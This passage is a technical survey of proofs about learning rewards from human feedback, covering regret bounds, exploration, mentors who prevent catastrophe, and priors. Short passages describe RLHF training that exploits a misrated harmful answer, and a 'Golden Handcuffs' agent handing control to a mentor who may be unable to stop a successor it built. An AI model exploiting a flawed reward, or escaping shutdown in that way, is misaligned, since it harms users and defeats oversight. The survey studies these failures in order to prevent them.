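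*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) explains that even a learner that knows exactly what the person would do in every situation they reach can't identify the reward function. This holds whether the person always acts optimally or makes mistakes according to one of two standard models. The reward functions that fit the person's behaviour form an unbounded set, called the *feasible set*, and can lead to different behaviour in a new environment.

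When a person always acts optimally, their behaviour leaves two things about their reward function ambiguous. The first is how bad they consider the actions they never take. If someone never drives through red lights, a learner can infer that they consider doing so no better than stopping, but not whether they dislike it slightly or treat it as absolutely prohibited. The second is how reward is divided among the steps of a task, because *reward shaping* can move reward between steps without changing which behaviour is best. For example, a learner may attribute a person's satisfaction to reaching the kitchen or to the steps on the way there.

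Watching less skilled people can reduce the first kind of ambiguity. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that observes one optimal expert and several weaker ones, such as a professional racing driver and some trainees, and knows a limit on how much worse each weaker expert performs. If a trainee takes a corner differently from the professional but is known to lose at most a little by it, the trainee's line can't be much worse. In the paper's small example, the professional's choice shows only that one action is at least as good as another, while the trainee's choice also limits how much better it can be. The feasible set hardly shrinks unless the trainee behaves differently from the professional and does nearly as well.

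Poiani and colleagues proved that estimating the feasible set takes more samples with several experts than with one. They also showed that sampling every situation equally often is the best strategy in the worst case, provided the weaker experts are close enough to optimal. In their setting the learner can request a sample from any situation, which a household robot usually can't do.

If nothing narrows the feasible set, the learner still has to decide how to act. Lazzati and Metelli divide existing methods into three groups. Some pick any reward function that fits, which often fails in a new environment. Others plan for the worst reward function that fits, which can make the learner too cautious. The third group averages over the reward functions that fit. Lazzati and Metelli take this approach and give an efficient way to estimate the average from a fixed set of demonstrations. They also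 point out that averaging is not entirely neutral, because giving equal weight to every reward function within a fixed range makes some behaviours more likely than others from the start.

The argument for speed depends on feedback making errors rarer. For the coffee robot, feedback from the first building stops helping as soon as the robot can predict which way the person turns. A faster learner reaches that point sooner but is no less likely than a slower one to turn the wrong way in the next building. A different kind of feedback would help, such as one morning in a building with another layout, or a question about why the person turns left.

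### From an accurate estimate to few mistakes

Even when the data do identify the reward function, an accurate estimate may not lead to good behaviour unless it is accurate for every action. Suppose each estimated reward is within 0.1 of the true one, and the learner takes the action with the highest estimate. At worst it has underrated the best action by 0.1 and overrated the chosen one by 0.1, so it loses at most 0.2 and makes no mistakes if losses of up to 0.2 are tolerated.

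However, the bound for comparisons limits the average error over the pairs that people compared. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case where this average goes to zero while the learner keeps behaving badly. A delivery robot that can take the road or cut through a garden, and can ring the bell or not, illustrates their case. The true rewards are as follows.

| Delivery | True reward |
|---|---|
| By road, rings the bell | 0.1 |
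| By road, doesn't ring | 0 |
| Through the garden, rings the bell | −0.9 |
| Through the garden, doesn't ring | −1 |

Suppose the robot receives 1,000 comparisons. In 999 of them, the person compares the two garden deliveries, which differ only in the bell. In the other one, the person compares garden and road, both without the bell. The rewards in that pair differ by 1, so under Bradley–Terry the person has a 27% chance of picking the garden. If the person does, maximum likelihood gives the garden a positive weight, because no other answer contradicts it, and the robot cuts through the garden on every delivery.

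The one misjudged pair barely affects the average error. Its estimate is off by about 2.4, but it is only one pair in a thousand, so it adds less than 0.006 to the mean squared error. With a million comparisons divided in the same way, it would add almost nothing, but the robot would still have a 27% chance of ending up in the garden. Zhu and colleagues simulated their example with 10 to 500 comparisons, a hundred times for each size, and found that the estimate improved steadily but the resulting behaviour didn't.

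Their remedy is *pessimism*. The learner finds the range of reward functions that are plausible given the data and judges each behaviour by its lowest value within that range. With only one answer about the garden, the range of plausible values for it is very wide, so the lowest is poor and the robot takes the road. The loss then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The data only have to cover the best behaviour well, because the learner avoids whatever they don't cover. But a pessimistic robot also avoids good options that nobody has asked about.

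The gap is wider for language models, because training against a learned reward changes which answers the model produces. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of strength τ, the best the training can do is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(learned reward / τ)

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 times. The answer's true reward is −10, but the reward model scores it at +10. The reward model correctly scores all other answers at 0, so its average error over the original model's answers is only 0.002. With τ = 1, training multiplies the relative weight of the harmful answer by about 22,000, and the new model gives that answer 69% of the time. With τ = 2, the new model gives it about 1.5% of the time, but the stronger penalty also limits real improvements.

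A test on the original model's answers would probably miss this error. A sample of 1,000 comparisons contains 2,000 answers, so the harmful one has about an 18% chance of appearing at least once. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore evaluates a reward model by the true reward of the behaviour it produces, instead of the usual measure of prediction error. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the true reward rose and then fell as training against a learned reward continued.

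One partial remedy is to refit the reward model as the language model changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the original model's answers no longer converges on the right parameters for the updated model. Its method gives more weight to old comparisons that resemble what the language model now produces, then retrains the reward model. Retraining only once every several updates was enough to clearly improve results on summarization and chatbot tasks. But reweighting can't add information about answers missing from the old comparisons.

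For such answers, the learner needs feedback on its current behaviour. Every correction to the halving and ellipsoid learners concerns something they have just done or proposed, so their guarantees apply directly to mistakes. A learner trained on a fixed set of comparisons may need very little feedback to predict people's answers well, but still make its worst mistakes after it starts acting on those predictions.

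## Proofs about the cost of exploring, including harm that cannot be undone

A learner that needs feedback on its own behaviour has to try things, and some of them will turn out badly. Suppose an assistant books a restaurant for someone every evening. It has data showing that the person rates the usual restaurant 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, but no data on a new one. If the person would rate the new restaurant 0.9, an assistant that sticks to the usual one loses 0.3 every evening and never gets the feedback that would correct it. If the person would rate the new restaurant 0.1, one visit loses 0.5.

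Regret puts both losses on the same scale. Over 100 evenings, an assistant that never tries the new restaurant has a regret of 30 if the new one is better and 0 if it is worse. One that tries it on the first evening, then always goes to the better restaurant, has a regret of 0 if the new one is better and 0.5 if it is worse. Exploring is an easy choice here because the worst result is one bad dinner.

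### Exploring with comparisons

Randomized Preference Optimization, an algorithm by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, explores by acting on random but plausible guesses about the reward. Each round has five steps:

1. The learner estimates the reward weights from all the comparisons so far, by maximum likelihood.
2. It draws a random set of weights from a bell-shaped distribution around that estimate. The distribution is narrow for features that past comparisons covered well and wide for the others.
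3. It uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find behaviour that would be nearly best if the drawn weights were true.
4. It runs this behaviour once and the previous round's behaviour once, and the person says which run was better.
5. It adds the answer to its data.

Step 2 makes the learner explore. For example, when the delivery robot has received only one comparison between the garden and the road, its estimate for the garden is very uncertain. In some rounds it therefore draws weights that make the garden look attractive, and drives through it. The person usually prefers the run by road, so the range of plausible weights narrows and the robot draws such weights less and less often. Exploring ruins some flowers that a pessimistic robot would have spared by staying on the road throughout, but it lets the robot check whether the garden is a useful short cut.

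The proof relies on the drawn weights having at least a fixed chance, in every round, of being optimistic, which means predicting at least as much reward as the best behaviour really brings. Many earlier methods searched directly for the most promising uncertain behaviour, but Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that this is computationally intractable even in worlds with few situations.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of their algorithm after T rounds satisfies

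regret ≤ C · √(κ · d³ · T) · (ln(dT/δ))^(3/2)

As in the bounds on learning from comparisons, d is the number of features, C is an unspecified constant, and κ depends on the largest possible difference in reward, here between two runs. The regret in each round is the average shortfall of the two behaviours the learner runs. Ignoring the logarithm, quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the upper bound, and doubling the number of features multiplies it by about 2.8.

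Keeping regret this low takes a lot of feedback. In the worst case, a learner needs on the order of T comparisons to achieve regret of order √T, according to a 2023 result by Sekhari and colleagues that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues designed their second algorithm to need fewer. It collects runs in batches, waits until a batch would add a fixed proportion of new information, and then requests comparisons of only the most informative pairs. The number of batches grows with the logarithm of T, and the upper bound on regret rises only by a constant factor. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, the algorithm did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward, and it requested significantly fewer comparisons than the basic algorithm. The answers in this test were generated from the true reward, and nobody has shown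 that the results carry over to human teachers.

Another variant centres its random draws on zero instead of on the current estimate, so uncertainty alone determines what it tries. This learner may behave badly in every round, and its regret can grow in proportion to T. Yet the behaviour it outputs at the end has a shortfall of order √(κd³/T), up to logarithmic factors. So a proof that a learner finds good behaviour after few comparisons doesn't bound the harm it does while learning. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove no such guarantee for the low-regret version's final behaviour, and they leave open whether a single algorithm can achieve both low regret and good final behaviour.

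### Large differences in reward

The factor κ is about 5 if rewards can differ by at most 1, and about 22,000 if they can differ by up to 10. The upper bound on regret is proportional to the square root of κ, so it is about 66 times as high in the second case.

With a gap of 10, the bound is useless for a long time. Suppose there are ten features and, generously, that the constant and the logarithm both equal 1. The bound is then about 4,700 · √T. But no learner can lose more than 10 per round, so its regret never exceeds 10 · T, and the bound only falls below that after about 220,000 rounds. Until then, even a learner that behaved at random would satisfy it.

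Earlier bounds depend on κ in different ways. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues compare theirs with bounds by Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) and by Wu and Sun (2023). The table shows each bound's multiplier on √T for ten features, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Bound | Order | Gap of 1 | Gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | κ · d · √T | 51 | 220,000 |
| Wu and Sun | d³ · √(κT) | 2,300 | 148,000 |
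| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | √(κd³T) | 71 | 4,700 |

The comparison is rough because the three results cover different kinds of environment and their constants may differ. Pacchiano and colleagues have the lowest figure for small gaps, but their method requires the intractable search. Chen and colleagues (2022) avoided κ by assuming that the probability of preferring an option rises linearly with its reward. Answers then stay informative however large the gap, but the assumption doesn't match the Bradley–Terry model.

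Large gaps are common in language models, where nearly everyone may prefer one answer to another. Earlier researchers conjectured that exponential growth with the size of the gap was unavoidable. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) refutes the conjecture with what it describes as the first algorithm free of such growth. It also argues that the growth came from the earlier algorithms themselves, so a better analysis of them wouldn't have removed it.

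Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give a simple example in which an algorithm called VPO gets stuck. Of three possible answers, A has a reward of 1, and B and C each have a reward of 0. In each round, VPO draws two answers from its current behaviour, and a person compares them. VPO favours answers that might turn out much better than a fixed reference, which here consists mostly of A.

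There is a 4/9 chance that A is missing from the first comparison. VPO then still doesn't know how B and C compare with A, so it favours B and C. It goes on comparing them with each other, which reveals nothing about A. Li and Yan proved that, with a probability of at least 16%, VPO loses at least 0.5 in every round after the first for

½ · exp(r/τ)

rounds, where r is the largest possible reward and τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. They cite a value of 0.01 to 0.02 for τ in InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human comparisons. With r = 1 and τ = 0.02, the formula gives about 2.6 × 10²¹ rounds.

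If every new answer is compared with one from a poor fixed reference, the new answer wins nearly every time, so little can be learned from the person's choices. Li and Yan instead compare the current behaviour with the previous round's, as Randomized Preference Optimization also does. Their regret is of order T^((τ+1)/(τ+2)), which is close to √T when τ is small, and it no longer grows exponentially in any parameter. However, they proved this only for a fixed list of answers to a single prompt, and the bound grows with the square of the list's length. A language model can give so many different answers that the bound is far too high to be useful for one.

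### When the learner doesn't need to explore on purpose

The penalty for moving away from the original model may also remove the need for deliberate exploration. It leaves some probability on every answer the original model could give, so a learner that simply acts on its best estimate keeps trying alternatives. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that acting this way is enough for efficient learning from comparisons. Regret under such a penalty can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds, which is about 14 after a million rounds. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, proved similarly slow growth for other penalties, provided the available options cover all the features well.

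These results give limited reassurance about safety, because regret here compares the learner with the best behaviour under the penalty, which still includes some bad answers. With τ = 1, an answer with a reward of −3 keeps about 5% of its original weight relative to an answer with a reward of 0. A learner that gives the bad answer as often as this weighting implies has no regret, even though people keep receiving that answer.

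### What sublinear regret permits

Most of these bounds establish that regret is *sublinear*, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of actions. If regret after T actions is √T, the total loss is 100 after 10,000 actions and 1,000 after a million. The average loss per action falls from 0.01 to 0.001, but the total grows tenfold. *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (2025) has a typical guarantee of this kind. Its bound on average regret shrinks in proportion to √(log T / T), but its bound on total regret keeps rising.

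Suppose a loss of 1 stands for one seriously harmed patient. A medical system with a regret of √T would harm 100 of its first 10,000 patients and 1,000 of its first million. This system has learned successfully by the usual standard of regret theory, but sublinear regret doesn't guarantee that the harm ever stops.

Even sublinear regret may be out of reach if the people giving feedback are consistently a little wrong. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, studied a learner that gets comparisons from M sources, such as several raters or automated judges. They measure how far each source's probability of preferring an option differs from an ideal judge's, and add up these differences over K rounds. If the sum for every source is at most ω, their algorithm has regret of order

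√(K/M) + ω

up to logarithms. They also proved that no algorithm can do better than the larger of the two terms.

With 10,000 rounds and four sources that are each off by one percentage point every time, the first term is 50 and ω is 100, so the regret is of order 150. With 100 sources, the first term falls to 10 but ω stays at 100. The extra sources speed up learning, but in the worst case they do not reduce an error that all of them share. If the error stays at one percentage point forever, ω grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and no learner can guarantee sublinear regret.

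A learner that treats such answers as unbiased can do much worse. Shi and colleagues constructed a case in which its regret is of order ω · √K, or K if that is smaller. With the numbers above, this is 10,000, equivalent to losing everything in every round. Their algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons it is still very uncertain about, so a small bias in them can't mislead it for long.

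### A small chance of catastrophe per action

Adding up losses makes sense only if later successes can make up for earlier failures. Suppose instead that every action a system takes while learning has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, meaning harm that nobody can repair. A system that needs 100 actions to learn has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of avoiding catastrophe, while one that needs only 10 has about a 90% chance.

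Learning ten times faster therefore helps a great deal. Making each action ten times safer helps just as much, since 100 actions with a risk of 0.1% each also leave a 90% chance of avoiding irreversible harm. Neither is enough if some risk remains after learning. A system with a lasting risk of 0.01% per action has only a 37% chance of completing its next 10,000 actions without such harm.

Sublinear regret is a very weak guarantee when each loss is the chance of a catastrophe. A total regret of 100 over 10,000 actions could mean a 1% risk with each action, and the system's chance of getting through all of them without a catastrophe would then be about 2 in 10⁴⁴. With a million actions and a total regret of 1,000, the average risk per action would be only 0.1%, but a catastrophe would be even more likely.

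Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replaced the sum with a product. In each step t, the payoff μ_t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, given that none has happened yet. The learner's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is

μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T

A *mentor*, such as a doctor supervising a medical system, can show the learner what to do in the current situation. Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's. If the mentor is perfectly safe, regret equals the learner's chance of causing a catastrophe.

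Plaut and colleagues require regret to be *subconstant*, which means that total regret, not just average regret, must approach zero as T grows. T is the planned length of the whole run, so the risk a learner has already taken doesn't have to shrink as it takes more actions. Instead, a learner that expects to run for longer sets stricter rules for itself from the start, and its total risk is lower than it would be over a shorter planned run.

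The learner never observes its payoffs, just as people in reality can see whether an action killed someone but not that it had a 0.3% chance of doing so. The learner gets all its feedback by asking the mentor, because if it could find out only by trying, it could not tell a wonderful action from a disastrous one beforehand.

### Why asking too rarely is dangerous

Plaut and colleagues proved that, in general, a learner must either keep asking its mentor questions at a constant rate or accept near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the time horizon T, worst-case regret approaches 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

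A medical version of their construction shows how this happens. A system chooses between two treatments based on a test reading from 0 to 1. The scale has 10,000 bands. In each band, one treatment is perfectly safe and the other has a small risk, which rises from zero at the edges of the band to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. Which treatment is safe varies from band to band with no pattern, so asking about one band gives no information about the others.

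Suppose the system treats a million patients, with readings spread evenly over the scale, and asks the mentor 1,000 times. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the bands. In those bands it has to guess, and it is wrong about half the time, so it gives about 450,000 wrong treatments. Each wrong treatment has an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, but the system's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is about 1 in 77,000.

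In this example, 10,000 well-placed questions would have been enough to learn everything. But in longer runs the worst case has more bands, always more than the number of questions the learner can ask, and the risk from each wrong guess stays high enough to add up. The theorem conflicts with a simple reading of the speed argument, which treats needing less feedback as safer, because asking for less feedback can make a learner dangerous when the mentor is its only source of information.

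### When a learner can become safe and self-sufficient

The example depends on a mentor whose decisions follow no simple rule. Plaut and colleagues also proved that the learner's regret and its rate of asking can both approach zero if two kinds of condition hold.

The first concerns how complicated the mentor's behaviour may be. The learner must know a set of candidate policies that includes the mentor's and has a finite Littlestone dimension. A finite *VC dimension* is enough if situations don't arrive in the worst possible order. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the set contains a policy matching every possible combination of answers. For example, the set of possible limits on how loud a person wants music to be has an infinite Littlestone dimension but a VC dimension of only 1. If volumes come from a reasonably spread-out distribution instead of an adversary,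 the learner can find the person's limit with few mistakes.

The second condition, *local generalization*, concerns how well advice carries over from one situation to another. If x and x′ are two situations, the mentor's action for x′ must be almost as safe in x as the mentor's action for x itself. The difference in the chance of avoiding catastrophe can be at most

L × (distance between x and x′)

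for some constant L. If L is 0.5 and the situations are 0.01 apart, following the advice from x′ adds at most half a percentage point to the risk in x.

The learner keeps a weight for each candidate policy, picks a policy at random according to the weights, and considers the action it recommends. At random times it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the candidates that were wrong. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the recommended action. Like the "knows what it knows" learner, it asks when it is unsure, but it can act before all the candidates agree.

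The weights limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the distance rule limits how dangerous each mistake can be. The total risk is at most the product of these two limits. Without the distance rule, a fast learner would make few mistakes, but any of them could be fatal. The rule ensures that the learner makes mistakes only close to situations where the mentor has already shown the same action to be appropriate.

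If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, then over T steps regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to constants and logarithms. For a million steps and n = 1, this gives a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions, or one question for every ten steps.

Plaut and colleagues think some assumption like local generalization is necessary. Without it, the smallest departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, so the learner would have to make no mistakes. They proved that avoiding every mistake is impossible for some sets of policies, even when the sets have finite VC dimension and the situations are spread out. The mentor must also be safe, since the theorem only guarantees that the learner does nearly as well as the mentor. They suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

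### Getting things done in an irreversible world

A learner that only has to avoid catastrophe doesn't have to be useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to a learner that must also earn reward, in a world where its actions can permanently change what is possible later.

They illustrate the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell beforehand which is which. Some definitions of regret miss this problem because they compare the learner with a better policy only in the situations the learner reaches. A learner that has entered Hell has no further regret, because every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead run the mentor and the learner separately from the same starting point.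 If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the learner's regret grows by 1 at every step after the first.

Under this definition, sublinear regret is a much stronger guarantee. A learner with a 10% chance of entering Hell at the start has an expected regret of about T/10, which grows in proportion to T. To achieve sublinear regret, a learner must therefore make its chance of entering Hell approach zero as T grows.

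The proof starts with an ordinary learner that gets the right answer after every step, then changes it so that it gets answers only at random times. Adding the distance rule makes the learner avoid catastrophe. Finally, Plaut and colleagues split regret into the loss from reaching worse situations than the mentor and the loss from acting worse than the mentor would in the same situation. They proved that the total is at most T + 1 times the regret in the catastrophe problem. Because that regret approaches zero, the total grows more slowly than T. As far as they know, this is the first such guarantee for worlds with infinitely many situations, irreversible actions and no resets.

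Both the number of questions and the regret are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to constants and logarithms. The exponent is close to 1 unless n is small, as the table shows.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of steps with a question, in a million steps | In a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 5 | 32% | 18% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |

When each situation is described by n = 10 numbers, the learner may still be asking the mentor about more than a third of its steps after a billion steps. Real situations usually take far more than ten numbers to describe. The mentor's examples have to cover the whole space of situations, which grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but they expect that giving the learner a set of examples at the start would help considerably.

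The learner must also judge perfectly which situations are alike. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot on one X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot on another normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped sharply above 3 mm, a learner that compared only sizes would treat the spots as similar and confidently apply the wrong advice. This requirement is a demanding form of representational alignment, because the learner's judgments of similarity must match what is actually safe. Reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an open problem in machine learning.

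### Bayesian learners, and learners without a mentor

Earlier proofs about asking for help used Bayesian learners with a prior over possible worlds. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proved a regret bound for worlds with traps and no resets by letting the learner hand some actions over to an advisor. The learner acts on a randomly drawn plausible world, much as Randomized Preference Optimization acts on a drawn reward function, and a separate routine decides which actions to delegate. Plaut and colleagues point out that the advisor need only take safe actions and have some chance of taking the best one for the learner to become nearly optimal. But the proof requires finite numbers of hypotheses, situations and actions.

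Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, described an idealized pessimistic agent that does at least as well as its mentor. Its designers can make it as likely as they like, short of certainty, that the agent never causes an event of a given class that hasn't happened before. The agent avoids new disasters because they are new, so nobody has to tell it which events are bad. Cohen and Hutter give no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind. Both of these Bayesian approaches also rely on a prior that includes the true world or something close to it.

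*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a mentor as soon as a specified kind of catastrophic event first occurs. The mentor can then take precautions or shut the agent down, so the event must be defined to occur early enough for the mentor to limit the harm. The safety guarantees require that mentors never cause such an event themselves, even when they take over in a situation that other policies have created. The paper also notes that if the agent has already built a successor, the mentor may be unable to stop that successor even after taking control.

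Many systems will have no mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers a learner that has no mentor but can decline to act, for a guaranteed reward of zero. Acting can earn at most 1, but there is no limit to how much it can lose. The learner experiments only in situations familiar enough that an error can't be catastrophic, and works outwards from there. If every situation is far from anything familiar, it has no safe place to begin, and sublinear regret is impossible. It can still avoid all harm by never acting, but then it never learns which actions would have been good.

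## Proofs about what prior knowledge saves and what a wrong prior costs

A learner can also reduce its mistakes by starting with better guesses. The halving algorithm gives every candidate reward function equal weight, but its proof still works if a prior weights some more than others.

The starting weights add up to 1, and the learner always gives the answer that has more weight behind it. Each mistake then removes at least half of the remaining weight, instead of half of the list, so after m mistakes at most 1/2^m is left. The learner never discards the true reward function, so the remaining weight can't fall below w, the weight that the prior gave to the truth. Therefore

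mistakes ≤ log2(1/w)

Suppose a household robot has to learn ten yes-or-no house rules, such as whether it may enter the study. The answers can combine in 1,024 ways, and each combination is one candidate for the full set of rules.

| Prior | Weight on the truth | Mistakes, at most |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 candidates equally likely | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| A correct instruction settles six rules, leaving 16 candidates | 1/16 | 4 |
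| The truth gets one part in a million | 1/1,000,000 | 19 |
| The truth is not among the candidates | 0 | no limit |

The correct instruction lowers the ceiling on mistakes by six, one for each rule it settles. A prior that gives the truth a one-in-a-million chance raises the ceiling by only nine compared with treating all candidates alike.

Excluding the truth is much worse. Suppose the robot misunderstands the instruction, and all 16 remaining candidates allow it into the study. Its first correction there refutes all 16, and the proof doesn't cover what happens next. If the robot keeps using its list anyway, it will enter the study every time.

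A prior also can't favour every candidate, because the weights must add up to 1, so fewer than 32 candidates can have a ceiling of four mistakes or fewer. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, a 2019 textbook, shows that with K candidates, some sequence of situations forces any learner to make on the order of log K mistakes.

### Hedging against a wrong instruction

The robot can protect itself by trusting the instruction only partly. Suppose it spreads half of its weight evenly over the 16 candidates that fit the instruction and the other half evenly over all 1,024. If the instruction is right, the truth has a weight of at least 1/32, so the robot makes at most 5 mistakes. If the instruction is wrong, the truth still has a weight of 1/2,048, and the robot makes at most 11.

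| Weight on the instruction | Mistakes if it is right, at most | Mistakes if it is wrong, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 11 |
| 90% | 4 | 13 |
| 99% | 4 | 16 |
| 100% | 4 | no limit |

Compared with ignoring the instruction, the even hedge lowers the ceiling on mistakes by five if the instruction is right and raises it by one if the instruction is wrong. Judged by these ceilings, the hedge is worth using whenever the instruction has more than a one-in-six chance of being right. Raising trust from 90% to 100% doesn't lower the ceiling, and it removes the protection against a wrong instruction.

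This hedge treats an instruction that is wrong about one rule as worthless, although it is right about the other five. The robot could instead treat each of the six settled rules as 90% reliable. It then makes at most 4 mistakes if all six are right, 8 if one is wrong and 11 if two are wrong. It does worse than the even hedge only if the instruction is wrong about three or more rules.

All of these figures depend on the person following one of the candidates without exception. To allow for exceptions, the learner can halve the weight of a candidate that gives a wrong answer instead of discarding it. Each of the learner's mistakes then removes at least a quarter of the total weight, a step that *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) uses for learners with unequal starting weights. If the person departs from the best candidate k times,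 it follows that

mistakes ≤ 2.41 · (k + log2(1/w))

With 30 exceptions, the correct instruction lowers the maximum number of mistakes from 96, under the uniform prior, to 81. The exceptions account for most of those 81. Reducing the weights more gently helps somewhat. According to *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), it can bring the multiplier on k, the number of exceptions, close to 2 when k is large.

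### Naming the features that matter

Language can also tell a learner which features to consider. Amin and colleagues proved an upper limit on the number of mistakes in repeated inverse reinforcement learning. With a tolerance of 0.1, that limit is about 1,065 mistakes for ten features and about 102 for three, so a person who correctly says that only three of the ten features matter lowers it by a factor of about ten.

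Other kinds of information help the ellipsoid learner much less. If the person says whether each of the ten features is good or bad, every range of possible values halves, but the ceiling only falls to about 912. If the person says that seven features matter little, so that their values lie between −0.1 and 0.1 instead of −1 and 1, the ceiling falls to about 710. Ignoring features completely lowers the ceiling the most, but it is also the riskiest thing to do.

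Suppose a delivery robot considers only speed, pedestrians and flower beds, but the person also cares about noise at night. The person demonstrates a short route through a courtyard by day and a longer route around it at night. Because the robot has no feature for noise, the two tasks look identical to it, and it chooses the same route for both, which is wrong for one of them. No demonstration can correct this, so the number of mistakes can grow without limit.

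Regret is one measure of this loss. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) notes that if a model of rewards is wrong by up to ρ, a standard learner that assumes linear rewards can have a regret of ρT after T actions. With ρ = 0.05, that is 500 after 10,000 actions. But this is the worst case. A learner can misjudge how good its options are and still choose the right one, and the paper gives examples in which regret grows more slowly than T even though the model's errors are larger than the gap between the best action and the others.

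The learner can also use a proven ceiling to detect a missing feature. If three features are enough and the demonstrations are reliable, the learner can't make a 102nd mistake, so it can start with three features and switch to all ten if that mistake occurs. Its ceiling is then about 102 mistakes if the instruction was right and about 1,170 if it was wrong, only a tenth more than if it had used ten features from the start. This works only if the feature the person left out is among the other seven.

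### Thompson sampling and the entropy of the prior

The halving and ellipsoid learners receive a correction after each mistake. Many systems get less feedback and find out only how well their own action went. A common method for such systems is *Thompson sampling*. Like Randomized Preference Optimization, it acts on one randomly drawn candidate in each round. Thompson sampling draws that candidate according to the learner's current weights.

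Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, proved that over T rounds

expected regret ≤ √(Γ · H · T)

H is the *entropy* of the prior over which action is best, a measure of the learner's initial uncertainty. If n actions are equally likely to be best, H is ln n. Γ is an upper limit on the *information ratio*, which is the square of the expected loss in a round divided by the information the round provides about the best action.

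When Γ is small, the learner can lose a lot only in rounds where it learns a lot about the best action. It can learn at most H in total, so H also limits its total loss. Details of the reward function that don't affect which action is best don't count towards H.

Narrowing 1,024 equally likely candidates for the best action to 16 lowers H from 6.93 to 2.77. The bound grows with the square root of H, so it falls only by a factor of about 1.6 if Γ and T stay the same. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend linearly on d features, Γ is at most d/2. With ten features and 1,000 rounds, the bound falls from about 186 to 118.

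Narrowing the options can help far more if trying one action reveals nothing about the others. Γ can then be as high as half the number of actions that might be best, so narrowing them from 1,024 to 16 also lowers the maximum Γ. The two effects together reduce the bound by a factor of about 13.

The entropy can be infinite if actions vary continuously. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits* (2024) avoids this by measuring the entropy of a rounded version of the unknown parameters.

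However, Russo and Van Roy's expected regret is an average over the learner's own prior, so the bound depends on the prior being accurate. If a learner is certain which action is best, H and the bound are both zero, but if it is wrong, it never tries another action and loses something in every round.

### A wrong prior when feedback is limited

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, analyzed what happens when the truth has a low but nonzero weight, using two actions and two candidate reward functions. Suppose the assistant knows that the person rates the usual restaurant 0.5 and that the new one is either slightly better or slightly worse. If the new one is in fact better but the assistant gives that only 1% weight, it tries the new restaurant about one evening in a hundred at first. It learns nothing about the new restaurant on the other 99 evenings, so its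 mistaken belief lasts.

If the prior gives the truth a small weight p, the worst-case regret over T rounds is of order √(T/p). Reducing p by a factor of 100 multiplies this by 10. For a learner that gets a correction after every mistake, the same reduction raises the upper bound on mistakes by at most seven. When the prior is strong and accurate, so that p is close to 1, the regret is of order √((1 − p)T), and raising p from 0.9 to 0.999 divides it by 10. Liu and Li proved matching lower bounds in both cases. They also found nearly the same dependence on the prior in the known bound for EXP4, a method that doesn't use Bayes' rule.

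Guarding against a wrong prior also limits how much a learner can gain from a correct one when it sees only the result of the action it took. If it could see how every option would have turned out, its worst-case regret over n rounds would be of order √(n · ln(1/ρ)) for an option with prior weight ρ, so it could favour one option heavily without doing much worse on the rest. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) proves that this is impossible when the learner sees only the result of its own action. If there are K actions and the learner's worst-case regret is B when its favourite is best, its worst-case regret for some other action is at least of order nK/B.

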